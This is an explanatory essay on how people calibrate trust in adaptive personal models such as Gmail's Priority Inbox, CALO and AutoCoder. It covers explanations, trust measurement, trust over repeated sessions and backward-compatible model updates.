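# How people come to trust a model that learns about them, and what interpretable predictions and exploration tools contribute

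## Trust, assessment and models that learn about one person

An adaptive personal model is a learned model of one person that a system updates as that person uses it. Shopping sites build such models of their customers' tastes, and phones build them to decide which messages should interrupt their owners. The system's representation of the person, called its user model, may be a set of numerical weights, a page of text or a pattern of activity inside a neural network. Whatever form the model takes, the person has to decide many times a day how far to go along with its output. Three fields have studied this decision: human-computer interaction, explainable AI (the study of methods for showing why a learned model produces its outputs), and the oldest, research on trust in automation, which grew up around autopilots, ships and factory controllers.

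### A mail sorter

A simple case is a mail sorter that learns which messages its user wants first. Google launched one in 2010 under the name Priority Inbox, and Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, describe how it works. The system turns each message into a list of features *f*: how much of this sender's mail the user reads, whether the subject line contains terms the user has lately responded to, whether the user began the thread. A global model, trained on everybody's mail, gives each feature a weight *g*. A personal model adds a second weight *w*, which records only how this user differs from the crowd. The score and the resulting probability are

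s = Σ fᵢgᵢ + Σ fᵢwᵢ,  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where *p* is the probability that the user will act on the message within a set time. Nobody has to label anything. If the user opens or replies to a message, the system counts it as important, compares that outcome with *p*, and shifts the weights when the error exceeds a tolerance. A correction by hand shifts them further. Each user also has a personal threshold on *s* that divides important mail from the rest, and it moves at once when the user keeps marking messages in the same direction.

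The sorter was right about 80% of the time on its own behavioural measure. Learning about the individual helped a good deal. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the global model alone got 45% wrong, adding personal weights reduced that to 38%, and adding personal thresholds reduced it to 31%. These rates overstate everyday error, because people mostly mark a message by hand when the sorter has just got it wrong.

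### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is what the user does with the output, such as archiving the bottom half of a sorted inbox unread. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A user with forty messages and ten minutes may rely on a sorter she distrusts, while another may read everything out of habit despite trusting the sorter.

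People can trust an automated system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. They use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability. Trust can be well calibrated but have poor resolution. Someone who expects an 80%-accurate mail sorter to be right four times in five has matched her trust to its average accuracy, but she still doesn't know which fifth of her mail to check. For a personal model, it is more useful to apply a stricter standard, where calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, and accepting wrong outputs is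 over-reliance.

Suppose a user looks at twenty rankings in her first week and twenty in her fourth, and the sorter gets fourteen right in both weeks.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the user reports, out of 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Right rankings she is willing to act on | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Wrong rankings she is willing to act on | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Right rankings accepted plus wrong ones refused | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

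From week 1 to week 4, her reported trust rose, and the number of rankings she acted on went from 12 to 18. But she almost stopped distinguishing right rankings from wrong ones. In week 1 she accepted 79% of the right rankings and 17% of the wrong ones, and in week 4 she accepted 93% and 83%. A researcher who recorded only her trust rating, or only how often she followed the sorter, would conclude that week 4 went better.

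Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason for preferring the stricter standard: the point of trusting a system is to be able to anticipate its behavior. They imagine a classifier that is right only half the time but whose errors fall in a particular kind of case. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, the user can trust the classifier on some inputs and ignore it on others, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Trusting a model to be correct therefore means knowing the patterns that distinguish its correct predictions from its wrong ones. They call trust warranted or unwarranted according to whether it lets the user anticipate the system in this way. For example, someone who knows that a mail sorter ranks work mail well and family mail badly can use it for work mail and ignore its ranking of family mail.

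### One ranking or the whole sorter

A user can trust a ranking without trusting the model that produced it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction, which means being willing to act on one output, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably across the cases it will be used on.

To judge a single prediction, a person needs to see the reasons behind it in a form she can compare with what she already knows. "Why Should I Trust You?" gives the example of a doctor who sees that a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A user can check a mail sorter's reasons even more quickly. If the sorter put a message first because she normally answers that sender within the hour, she can tell immediately whether that is a good reason today.

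Ribeiro and colleagues show that a high test score can be misleading evidence about a whole model. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts kept out of its training. An explanation of one of its predictions then showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the message headers and would have failed on text from anywhere else. They recommend looking at explanations for a varied set of representative predictions as well as the score. Trust in a personal model needs similarly varied evidence, including evidence about situations that haven't come up yet. A month of good rankings while the user is settled in a job is weak evidence of how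 well the model will rank things in the week they start a new one.

### Why a personal model is hard to test

Collecting that evidence is much harder for a model of one person than for a newsgroup classifier. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) treat this as a software testing problem, where an "oracle" is whoever or whatever can tell a correct output from an incorrect one. A mail sorter's only oracle is its user, who probably knows nothing about testing. No outside test set exists, because nobody else has a record of what this person wants to read first. Developers cannot easily check the model for the user either. The Gmail team examined only the models of their own accounts when debugging and tuning. The user's behaviour is an imperfect substitute for their verdict, since people open plenty of mail that they would admit is unimportant.

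Users also have limited patience for testing. Groce and colleagues expect them to judge perhaps fewer than ten cases, based on earlier work on people testing their own spreadsheets. Even ten checks leave a sorter's accuracy very uncertain. If a user checks ten rankings at random and finds eight of them right, the 95% confidence interval for the sorter's true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. If the sorter is wrong one time in five, ten random checks will still reveal no mistakes about one time in nine.

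The model also changes between uses. Groce and colleagues treat a retrained classifier as a new program and assume no relationship between tests of the old one and tests of the new one. This assumption is strict, because a small shift in the weights will leave most rankings unchanged. Earlier checks presumably keep some of their value, but the user cannot tell how much.

They propose choosing which cases the user checks. An interface can show her the outputs with the lowest confidence scores, or those least like anything in the training data. The best methods produced sets of 5 to 25 items in which 80% were failures, even where the classifier was 80% accurate, and they found at least three times as many failures as random testing. Two of the methods also found "surprise failures", where the classifier had assigned high confidence to a wrong label. This helps a user who has only five minutes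 for testing. But a sample picked for its failures doesn't show how often the classifier goes wrong, only where, and a user who sees eight mistakes in ten could easily abandon a classifier that suits her well.

### Explanations and what they leave in the user's head

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. Gmail's Priority Inbox added such explanations in December 2010. In *A Priority Inbox update*, Takacsi-Nagy (2010) wrote that users had wanted to know why Gmail classed certain messages as important, and that they could now hover over a message's importance marker to find out. He also reported that typical Priority Inbox users spent 15% less time on email than other Gmail users, but that figure predates the explanations, so they cannot account for it.

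A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many inputs, for instance that mail from people the user often answers comes first and newsletters come last. The sorter's weights can in principle be inspected, but there are many hundreds of them, and reading through the list doesn't give anyone an overall picture. Collecting many local explanations may not give one either. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that a flexible model can use the same feature differently depending on which other features are present, so two accurate local explanations can appear to contradict each other.

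A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, in order to explain it. To build one, a designer feeds the complex model many inputs, records the outputs, and fits something readable, such as a short list of weighted words, to those pairs. Because the method needs only inputs and outputs, it is model-agnostic, and a designer can replace the underlying model without making users learn a new style of explanation. A surrogate may cover the whole model or only inputs similar to one case, as in LIME, a method for explaining single predictions of any model. Often only the second kind is feasible. For example, it is easy to explain why a classifier labels "This is not bad" as praise, but no short set of rules will cover how it treats every English sentence.

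Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains. One can measure a surrogate's fidelity by checking how often it agrees with the model on a sample of inputs. More faithful explanations are usually harder to read, and readers differ in how much complexity they will tolerate. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which users found 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently analysed 29,050. An explanation that is faithful near one message may not be faithful for the rest of the inbox. Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the model is right. A faithful explanation of a bad ranking lets the user see that the ranking is bad, but an unfaithful one can give her a sensible reason that played no part in the ranking, and she cannot detect this from the explanation alone.

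She ends up with a mental model, her own account of how the system works ("anything from the school goes to the top"). Both explanations and her own observations shape it. Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: performance, or what the automation does; process, or how it does it; and purpose, or why somebody built it. People infer one from another, so a user who has seen a run of good rankings will often assume that the sorter's method is sensible without having seen it. Trust that rests on only one of the three tends to be fragile.

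### How researchers measure trust

Most of the evidence on trust comes from asking people about it. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covers 23 empirical studies, only seven of which defined trust. Surveys were the most common measure, followed by interviews and focus groups. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on uncanny, almost-human agents. In that review, 46 studies used self-report alone and seven looked at behaviour, but five of those seven relied on hypothetical scenarios or static representations of an agent.

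Rating scales measure trust by asking people how much they agree with a set of statements. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who had used a fact-checking system rated ten statements from 1 to 5, including "I can always rely on the AI system to find information about claims". Agreeing with that statement raises the trust score, but nobody should agree with it about a system that makes mistakes. Still, according to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues validated a 12-item trust scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system. But the score shows only how much people trust a system, not whether their trust is well judged. Participants also usually fill in the questionnaire afterwards, so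 it may miss the moment when trust rose or broke, a limitation that *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) acknowledges in its own scales.

Acceptance of advice is closer to what matters because it records what people do. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that agreement alone does not show reliance, since the user might have made the same choice unaided. Most of the 22 studies they review split the decision into more than one step, so a researcher can record the user's own answer before showing the advice, then count separately the wrong advice she accepted and the right advice she refused. This design suits a mail sorter poorly, because the user has to read a message to form her own view of it, and by then the sorter can no longer save her time.

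In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking as they work. This is the most direct way to study their mental models, and it can reveal a bad reason behind a correct choice, which counting acceptances cannot. But it misses whatever people do without noticing, such as no longer checking the bottom of the inbox, and talking may make them more careful than they would be at home. No single measure captures all of this, so *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) separately measures the trust people report, their agreement with the system's verdict, and whether they catch errors in its reasoning.

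### The claim under test

The claim under test is that a person needs both interpretable predictions while using an adaptive personal model and tools for exploring it in order to assess it. Exploration tools let her see what the model would do with other inputs or settings. The reasons shown with each ranking can help her decide whether to trust that prediction, while exploration can help her decide whether to trust the model itself, because it shows her how the model handles cases that have not yet come up.

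This claim about what assessment requires is separate from the claim that explanations and tools raise trust, and either could be true without the other. The explanation of the newsgroup classifier was valuable because it gave people reason to trust the classifier less. A friendly line of text under every message might raise users' ratings of a sorter without making them any better at spotting its mistakes. Testing the claim about assessment requires comparing how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones with and without the explanations and tools.

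One fair objection to the "only if" is that people judge many things by their track record. Jacovi and colleagues accept a system's outward behaviour, alongside its reasoning, as a possible basis for warranted trust, so a few weeks of watching the inbox might be enough. But a mail sorter's user sees some of its mistakes more easily than others. She notices immediately when it puts a trivial message at the top, but if it buries an important one, she may never open it and go on believing that the sorter is working well.

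## Two learning assistants, CALO and AutoCoder

CALO was an assistant that could answer meeting requests and hand work to colleagues. A wrong prediction about what its user wanted could do more damage than a mistake by a mail sorter, which only puts messages in order, so users had more reason to ask whether they should trust it. Researchers asked CALO's test users what affected their trust. AutoCoder did a narrower job, labelling interview transcripts, but researchers used it to compare people who saw explanations with people who didn't, which the CALO study had not done.

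### CALO, an office assistant

SRI, a research institute in California, began work in 2003 on CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. *Artificial intelligence*, SRI's short history of the project, describes CALO as SRI's part of a five-year, $150 million programme that involved more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme. SRI later used the work to create Siri, the voice assistant that Apple acquired in 2010.

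CALO was an assistant for managing time and tasks. Its user decided what needed doing and which jobs to delegate, and CALO carried them out within limits she set. It could schedule meetings, handle expense claims and plan a client's visit. If she told it to register her for a conference and her travel budget was too small, it warned her and suggested applying for a grant or postponing an equipment purchase. It also estimated whether she would finish her tasks on time. When a deadline looked doubtful, it asked her about it, and if she didn't reply, it could give the task to somebody else. In the version the team delivered in 2006, the calendar changes and emails were real, but purchases and conference registrations were simulated.

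The calendar component, PTIME, learned when and how its user liked to meet. It learned from her behaviour, by asking her for information, and from her direct advice. She could also give the wider system standing instructions, such as not to reschedule meetings with a particular colleague. PTIME's designers expected her to grow more confident in it as it learned, and so to let it decide more on its own, including whether to accept a meeting, when to hold it, and how much to reveal about her calendar while negotiating a time. This plan is safe only if her confidence grows no faster than PTIME learns. Otherwise, she will hand over decisions that it is not yet ready to make.

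### What CALO's test users wanted

In *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents*, Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton (2008) studied what influenced test users' trust in CALO. They identified eight themes and offered guidelines for designing adaptive agents that people can trust.

Usability was one theme, and it had little to do with how CALO reasoned. People who find a large, unfinished prototype awkward to use may give up on it before they can assess its decisions, and explanations cannot fix a confusing calendar screen. In *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009) studied how the intended users of an adaptive calendar tool scheduled meetings and liked to receive reminders, then redesigned the tool around what they had learned. They stress that such a tool must be usable for people to adopt it and keep using it.

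Another theme was that users felt ignored. They had put effort into telling CALO what they wanted but saw no sign that it had made any difference. This complaint is especially serious for an adaptive personal model, because the model depends on its user's corrections and will get few of them once she decides they are pointless. When a correction does change the model, showing her what changed would help.

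Users also wanted to ask questions specific to their situation. Someone whose meeting request has been pending for an hour wants to know what is holding it up, and a general explanation of the scheduling method wouldn't include that. The right amount of detail was a separate theme. People differ in how much they want to read, and the same person may want one line about a routine meeting but a full explanation when the assistant moves an appointment with a client. The natural design is a short answer that users can expand.

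Two further themes were transparency, which means being able to see what the assistant is doing and why, and provenance, which means knowing where its information came from. If CALO moves a meeting because of a deadline, it matters whether the deadline came from the user's calendar, an email or CALO's own inference. Both were hard to provide because CALO combined hand-built knowledge with learned procedures and used several kinds of reasoning. A designer can explain a mail sorter's score, which is a sum, by listing the largest terms, but explaining a rescheduled meeting may mean retracing a plan, a forecast and a learned preference.

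The remaining themes were expectations and autonomy. An assistant that falls short of its user's expectations can lose her trust even if it works as designed, so it helps to tell her early what it can and cannot yet do. Users also wanted to verify CALO's work before letting it act alone. The PTIME designers had also expected users to hand over decisions gradually, but CALO's users would do so only if they could check the results.

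### Could explanations have met these concerns?

Glass and colleagues conclude that explanations "can address the majority of trust concerns identified by users". This is reasonable as a count of themes. Explanations could answer users' questions at the right level of detail, make the assistant's actions transparent, show where its information came from, and help users adjust their expectations and check results. Usability is the only theme that explanations clearly could not address.

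But addressing a concern about trust doesn't necessarily make the system more trustworthy. Suppose a user complains that CALO ignores her preference for afternoon meetings, and she is right because PTIME recorded her corrections but gave them too little weight. An honest explanation would confirm her suspicion and lower her trust, while a vague message thanking her for her feedback might raise it. We can't tell from what users say they want whether an explanation would raise or lower their trust.

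The conclusion is therefore based on what users wanted. The study did not compare CALO with and without explanations. A direct test would have randomly assigned users to one of the two versions, let some meetings go wrong in known ways, and counted how many bad decisions each group caught and how many good ones it overruled.

The three researchers and another colleague were also developing an explanation system for CALO, the Integrated Cognitive Explanation Environment (ICEE). McGuinness, Glass and colleagues write that a personal assistant should tell its user why it is doing what it is doing, and instill trust that it is applying sound knowledge of the task. The researchers therefore already had a remedy in mind when they approached the users' complaints, though this doesn't discredit what the users told them. A team of machine-learning specialists might have read "being ignored" as a fault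 in the learning.

People may also ask for explanations that they would rarely open. In *Are Explanations Always Important?*, Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012) interviewed 21 people about everyday adaptive software. The participants tended to think that viewing an explanation would be more trouble than it was worth, and they could understand some systems without one. This is compatible with the CALO finding, because mistakes mattered less in the everyday software, whereas CALO could commit its user to a meeting or give away her work. A reasonable guess is that people want explanations more when a mistake would have worse consequences for them. If so, a personal assistant needs explanations mostly for its consequential decisions, and users would not read reasons listed under every calendar entry.

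### AutoCoder, which learns to label transcripts

Social scientists often analyse an interview by dividing its transcript into segments and giving each one a label, called a code. The work takes hours, and the set of codes usually suits only one project. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) describes AutoCoder, an assistant that learns to label segments from its user. The user labels three segments by hand, and AutoCoder predicts labels for the rest. Whenever she changes a label, AutoCoder adds her choice to its training data and updates its predictions.

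AutoCoder uses a variant of naive Bayes, a simple method of classification that treats each feature of a text as a separate piece of evidence. In its basic form,

P(code | segment) ∝ P(code) × P(f₁ | code) × P(f₂ | code) × …

where each *f* records whether a feature, such as a word or a question mark, is present in the segment or absent from it. Suppose that only two codes are possible, "Seeking Information" and "Information Gained", and that both are equally common. If question marks occur in 80% of the segments with the first code and 20% of those with the second, a question mark makes "Seeking Information" four times as likely as the alternative. If "why" is also three times as common under that code, a segment with both features favours it by twelve to one, a probability of 92%. Absence counts as well: without knowing anything else, a segment that has no question mark favours "Information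 Gained" by four to one. AutoCoder's variant can also use the segment before, because an answer often follows a question.

After three labels these estimates are very rough, so early predictions can easily be wrong and a few corrections can change many of them. The user therefore has to judge a model that changes as she works with it.

The explanations list the features that most influenced a prediction. For example, she might see that a question mark often means a segment is "Seeking Information". Before building the prototype, Kulesza and colleagues tested similar explanations on paper with nine students who had no experience of machine learning. At first, almost all the students thought the computer looked for single keywords, and only one thought it considered relationships between parts of the text. After working with explanations, seven mentioned such relationships and five mentioned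 combinations of words. Five described the reasoning as probabilistic, though they still expected the probabilities to work like fixed rules.

The students' mental models had become richer, even though no program existed. A researcher had labelled the transcripts by hand and then changed 30% of the labels at random. The explanations were made up to look like a computer's reasons, and the students believed them. An explanation with no fidelity can evidently change a person's account of how a system works, so a more detailed mental model is not by itself a sign of a more accurate one.

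Kulesza and colleagues then tried the working prototype on 74 people, each of whom used two of its four versions. Every version listed influential words. Some added more of the program's logic, including explanations about absent features, and some added displays of its output, including a pie chart of how probable each code was. Many participants found the absence explanations unhelpful, and the version that added only logic caused the most frustration and effort. They liked the pie chart better, but a few seem to have relied on it too heavily, weakening the judgment that was supposed to correct the model. One used the chart to decide when unsure of a label, and another "felt like I HAD to agree with the program". The study also let users edit the program's reasons, which is a different use of explanations from deciding whether to trust a prediction.

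### How trust changed during one session

Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf tracked people's trust while they worked with AutoCoder (*User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2016). The 15 participants were postgraduate students and non-academic university staff. One group used a version with explanations based on words, combinations of words and punctuation, and the other used a version without explanations. The task took 60 to 90 minutes.

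Each participant labelled three segments by hand. An alert then appeared, and they rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I trust the AutoCoder to assist me in coding the remaining ...". AutoCoder had not yet predicted anything, so this first rating measured only how inclined they were to trust it. AutoCoder then labelled the rest of the transcript, and participants accepted or corrected its labels. They rated the same statement again at regular intervals and in a final questionnaire. Participants thought aloud throughout, and the researchers said little beyond encouraging them to continue.

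With explanations, trust in AutoCoder followed a "hump". The paper illustrates this with participants 102 and 106, who both began with low trust. By the second rating, both thought AutoCoder was improving. Participant 106's trust rose, but 102's stayed the same because she wanted to give the system more time to learn. Both trusted it most at the third rating, when 106 thought it was "really, really getting there". By the fourth, he thought "it all started to go a little bit wrong". Participant 102 also pointed to the answers it was giving, and both returned to their initial level of trust.

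Participants 204 and 206, who received no explanations, also began with low trust, and neither ever rated AutoCoder higher than at the start. At the second rating, both complained that they could not tell how it made its decisions. At the third, 204 suspected that there was a pattern he hadn't found, and his trust fell, while 206's stayed level. Both had lost trust by the fourth. Participant 206 said he didn't expect the system to be right all the time, "but I don't know how it's doing it".

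Holliday and colleagues conclude that perceived ability mattered most to people with explanations, and missing transparency to people without them. In Lee and See's terms for the grounds of trust, people turned their attention to performance once they could see the process, and otherwise kept asking about the process. This effect of explanations would be useful, because a user who no longer puzzles over how AutoCoder works can spend more of her attention on whether its labels are right, which she needs to know before leaving the rest of the transcript to it.

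The think-aloud comments fit this reading, but the instructions may have encouraged them. Participants had to describe what they thought the system was doing and why. The group without explanations had to keep guessing with almost no information, and some of their frustration may have come from the exercise itself. The two kinds of complaint also overlap. When participant 206 remarked late in the session that AutoCoder had "thrown a few random ones in there", he might have meant that he couldn't follow its reasons or that its labels were bad.

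Holliday and colleagues also say that explanations help people form an accurate mental model, but the paper reports no test of accuracy. This claim calls for caution because the nine students with the paper transcripts formed fuller mental models from invented reasons.

The ratings also don't show whether trust was warranted. The two participants with explanations lost trust when they thought AutoCoder had got worse. If its labels really had got worse, these participants were tracking its performance well, and the explanations had succeeded. If its accuracy had held steady and they had just run into a few conspicuous mistakes, they lowered their trust too much. The researchers could have distinguished the two cases by comparing AutoCoder's labels with an expert's at each interval. They could also have counted the wrong labels each participant accepted, since participants had to accept or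 correct the labels anyway.

### What a single rating would have missed

A single rating at the end of a task can miss large differences in trust along the way. Suppose a user with explanations gives ratings of 3, 3, 5 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and a user without them gives 3, 3, 2 and 2. They differ by three points at the third rating but by only one at the end, which would easily be lost among the ordinary differences between people. Nor can we tell from the final score whether someone never trusted the system or came to trust it and then changed her mind, though in the second case she may have spent half an hour accepting labels with little checking.

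The overall difference in trust between the real groups was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence either way because the study was so small. Even if the 15 people were split as evenly as possible, into groups of seven and eight, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it exceeded about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a trust rating. Holliday and colleagues argue that someone who saw only the final ratings could have wrongly concluded that explanations had no effect. The more cautious conclusion would have been that the study was too small to show whether they had one.

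The two patterns are tentative. Holliday and colleagues found each pattern only in its own group, but they describe each in detail through only two participants, chosen because their comments were the most illuminating. They regard these four people as representative. Still, people who explain their reasons most clearly may have more orderly reasons, and in groups of seven or eight a few similar curves can arise by chance. The study is good evidence for asking about trust repeatedly, but weaker evidence that explanations make trust rise and then fall. It covers only one session, so it cannot show whether trust that has fallen recovers when the user returns the next day to a model that has learned more.

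## Trust across repeated sessions and model updates

Participants used AutoCoder for a single session, but someone who uses an adaptive model long term returns to it many times, and its accuracy may have changed between sessions.

### A house search in three sessions

*Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed 201 online workers through three sessions, held two days apart. In each session, participants did two house searches. Each search showed twelve houses and a description of someone's needs, such as those of a student who wanted a shared room for no more than €300 and had to be able to register with the municipality. Only one house met every requirement, and finding it earned a bonus of 25p. Participants could open the houses one by one, or press a button to see a recommender's pick, which they could submit immediately or after looking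 at its details.

The recommender did not learn. The researchers decided in advance whether it would be right or wrong throughout each session and randomly assigned participants to the eight possible sequences. At the end of each session, participants filled in a 12-item trust scale from 1 to 7. The website also recorded two kinds of reliance, which were whether participants asked for the suggestion and whether they submitted it after seeing it. The trust results exclude 26 people who never used the recommender.

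When a session with wrong answers came before two with right answers, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third, although the researchers had predicted that it would not recover. Reliance recovered less completely. In the third session's two searches, 53% and 72% of the people in this group who looked at the suggestion submitted it, compared with 84% and 89% in the group that had received only right answers. Each percentage comes from fewer than twenty people, so the gap is uncertain. Trust fell significantly whenever a session with wrong answers followed one with right answers.

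Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. Their main evidence is that people whose only good session came first reported more trust, averaged over the three sessions, than people whose only good session came last. But a user who gave no special weight to her first impression would show the same difference. Suppose her trust after each session is the share of sessions so far in which the recommender was right. If the good session comes first, her trust is 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, which averages 0.61. If it comes last, her trust is 0, 0 and 1/3, which averages 0.11, even though she ends at the same level. This rule doesn't fit all the results either, because it also predicts clear differences between the three groups that had two good sessions, and the study found none. A better test would compare final trust between people whose one good session came first and people whose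 one good session came second, because both groups have the same overall record and have just had a bad session.

More worryingly, a good first session made over-reliance more common in the second. About 36% of people who looked at a wrong suggestion in the second session submitted it if the recommender had been right in the first, but only about 8% did so if it had been wrong. (These percentages are pooled from the paper's figures for each group and search.) The effect did not last. In the third session, people who had just had a good second session submitted only about 9% of the wrong suggestions they looked at, perhaps because they had learned to check the details. Over the whole study, participants submitted 62% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones. This is good discrimination, but checking is easy in a house search because the requirements and the details of the house are on the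 same screen. Checking a mail sorter is harder because the user has to go and find the messages it moved out of sight.

### How many outputs it takes for trust to settle

Three ratings in a week show whether trust has changed but not why. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues (2017) asked for a rating after every output. Their 21 participants did a simulated factory job, deciding whether drinking glasses were good or faulty. They could not see the glasses, only a warning light controlled by an automatic quality monitor. After they passed a glass or sent it for examination, the screen showed its true condition, and they won or lost a fictitious $100. They then rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1. Each participant worked with four monitors, for 30 glasses each. The first was always right, and the others,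 in random order, were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

Trust in the perfect monitor reached its maximum after 13 glasses and stayed there. Trust in the other three began at around 0.6. It settled after 20 to 25 glasses for the 90% and 80% monitors and after 26 for the 70% monitor, though only four glasses remained to confirm that last result. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018) reports from the same experiment that trust in the 70% monitor eventually fell as low as 0.33, while trust in the 80% monitor rose slightly. Final trust was higher for the more accurate monitors.

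Failures affected trust more than successes did. One failure lowered it by 0.17 on average, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. The effect of successes levelled off at about 0.20 after four in a row, so it took several correct outputs to make up for one wrong one. This may be why trust held up at 80% accuracy but not at 70%. A monitor with 80% accuracy is right four times for every mistake, which is roughly enough to offset the loss of trust, but one with 70% accuracy is right only about 2.3 times.

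As participants gained experience, each failure reduced their trust in the monitor by less, and from about the nineteenth glass neither successes nor failures changed their ratings much. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust. It is sensible when a system stays the same, because one more result adds little to what the user already knows. But if the system is still changing, a user who has nearly stopped revising her opinion will be slow to notice.

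Reliance followed trust closely once trust had settled, with correlations of 0.92, 0.86 and 0.76 for the 90%, 80% and 70% monitors. But participants had no information except the light, so they couldn't tell which recommendations to reject. They were right to trust the 70% monitor less, but overriding it would lower their accuracy on average. Someone who always followed it would make the right decision 70% of the time, while someone who overrode it at random on one glass in five would be right only 62% of the time.

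Reaching this settled state would also take much longer outside the laboratory. A user whose assistant arranges two meetings a week will need about three months to see 25 outcomes, and she may never learn about some of its mistakes.

### Trust over weeks and months

Longer studies of AI assistants differ in how they find trust changes over time. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students used Copilot, an assistant that writes computer code. After using it in a lecture, 49.3% said their trust had increased and 16.9% said it had decreased. Decreases became more common after extended use, and the difference between the two periods was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Perhaps the students' own work exposed weaknesses that the lecture had not. Previous experience with Copilot made no significant difference.

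Trust can also rise steadily, at least within one session. *Authorship Drift* (2026) found that when people wrote with a language model, their trust in it rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their confidence in their own ability fell over the same turns, but less among people who trusted the model more.

Over longer periods, different aspects of trust can move in opposite directions. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves. Their ratings of AI's reliability rose, but their ratings of data safety fell from 5.5 in the second wave to 4.9 in the third. The paper interprets this as people calibrating their trust along several dimensions. The ratings show that people distinguished between reliability and data safety, but not that either judgment was accurate.

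Diaries are one way to study trust over weeks without waiting for a final questionnaire. For *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who turned to generative AI for emotional support kept a diary for two weeks. They wrote each entry a few minutes to a few hours after a conversation, answered questions about their trust, and could attach the transcript. This design is also promising for studying personal assistants, because a researcher could compare what the user felt with what the assistant had done that day.

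*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes work by Kahr and colleagues on repeated use. In their study of legal decisions, trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and when the errors occurred. In a field study, logistics professionals came to trust an AI system over time despite recognising its imperfections. *Open Questions* argues that these studies examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately, but not whether they can still reason without it, and that evidence over months is missing. This gap matters especially for a personal model, because if months of accepting suggestions make its user a worse judge, nobody else can take over checking it.

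### When a better model is harder to use

In the glass experiment, each monitor's accuracy stayed fixed, so what participants learned about it remained true. When a model adapts, what its user has learned about it can stop being true. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, study this problem for people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. A companion paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will need to return to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Because she still relies on the software for those patients, she now makes mistakes that she would not have made with the old version.

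Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

C = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model got right)

Suppose a mail sorter ranks 100 messages. An update raises the number it ranks correctly from 80 to 85, but it now gets ten messages wrong that it used to get right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
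|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. The five-point rise in accuracy is the net result of 15 repairs and 10 new errors.

Suppose the user had learned exactly which 20 messages the old sorter got wrong, and always ranked those herself. Together, she and the sorter got all 100 right. If she keeps the same habits after the update, she accepts ten wrong rankings, and the total falls to 90. She also keeps ranking 15 messages by hand that the sorter could now handle. The update helps her only once she learns which messages the new sorter gets wrong. If the update had instead fixed five old errors and introduced no new ones, the sorter would have reached the same 85% accuracy, and together they would still have gotten all 100 right without any change in her habits.

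Ordinary training takes no account of this. A classifier usually learns by minimising a loss L, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. The old model's answers don't enter into it, so the new model is free to fix one case and break another. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, which they call dissonance:

L_c = L + λ × D,  where D = L if the old model was right, and 0 otherwise

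The developer chooses λ. With λ = 2, training penalises a poor prediction three times as heavily on a case the old model got right as on one it got wrong. The researchers also tried penalising the new model for any departure from the old one's predictions, but this encourages it to copy the old model's mistakes as well.

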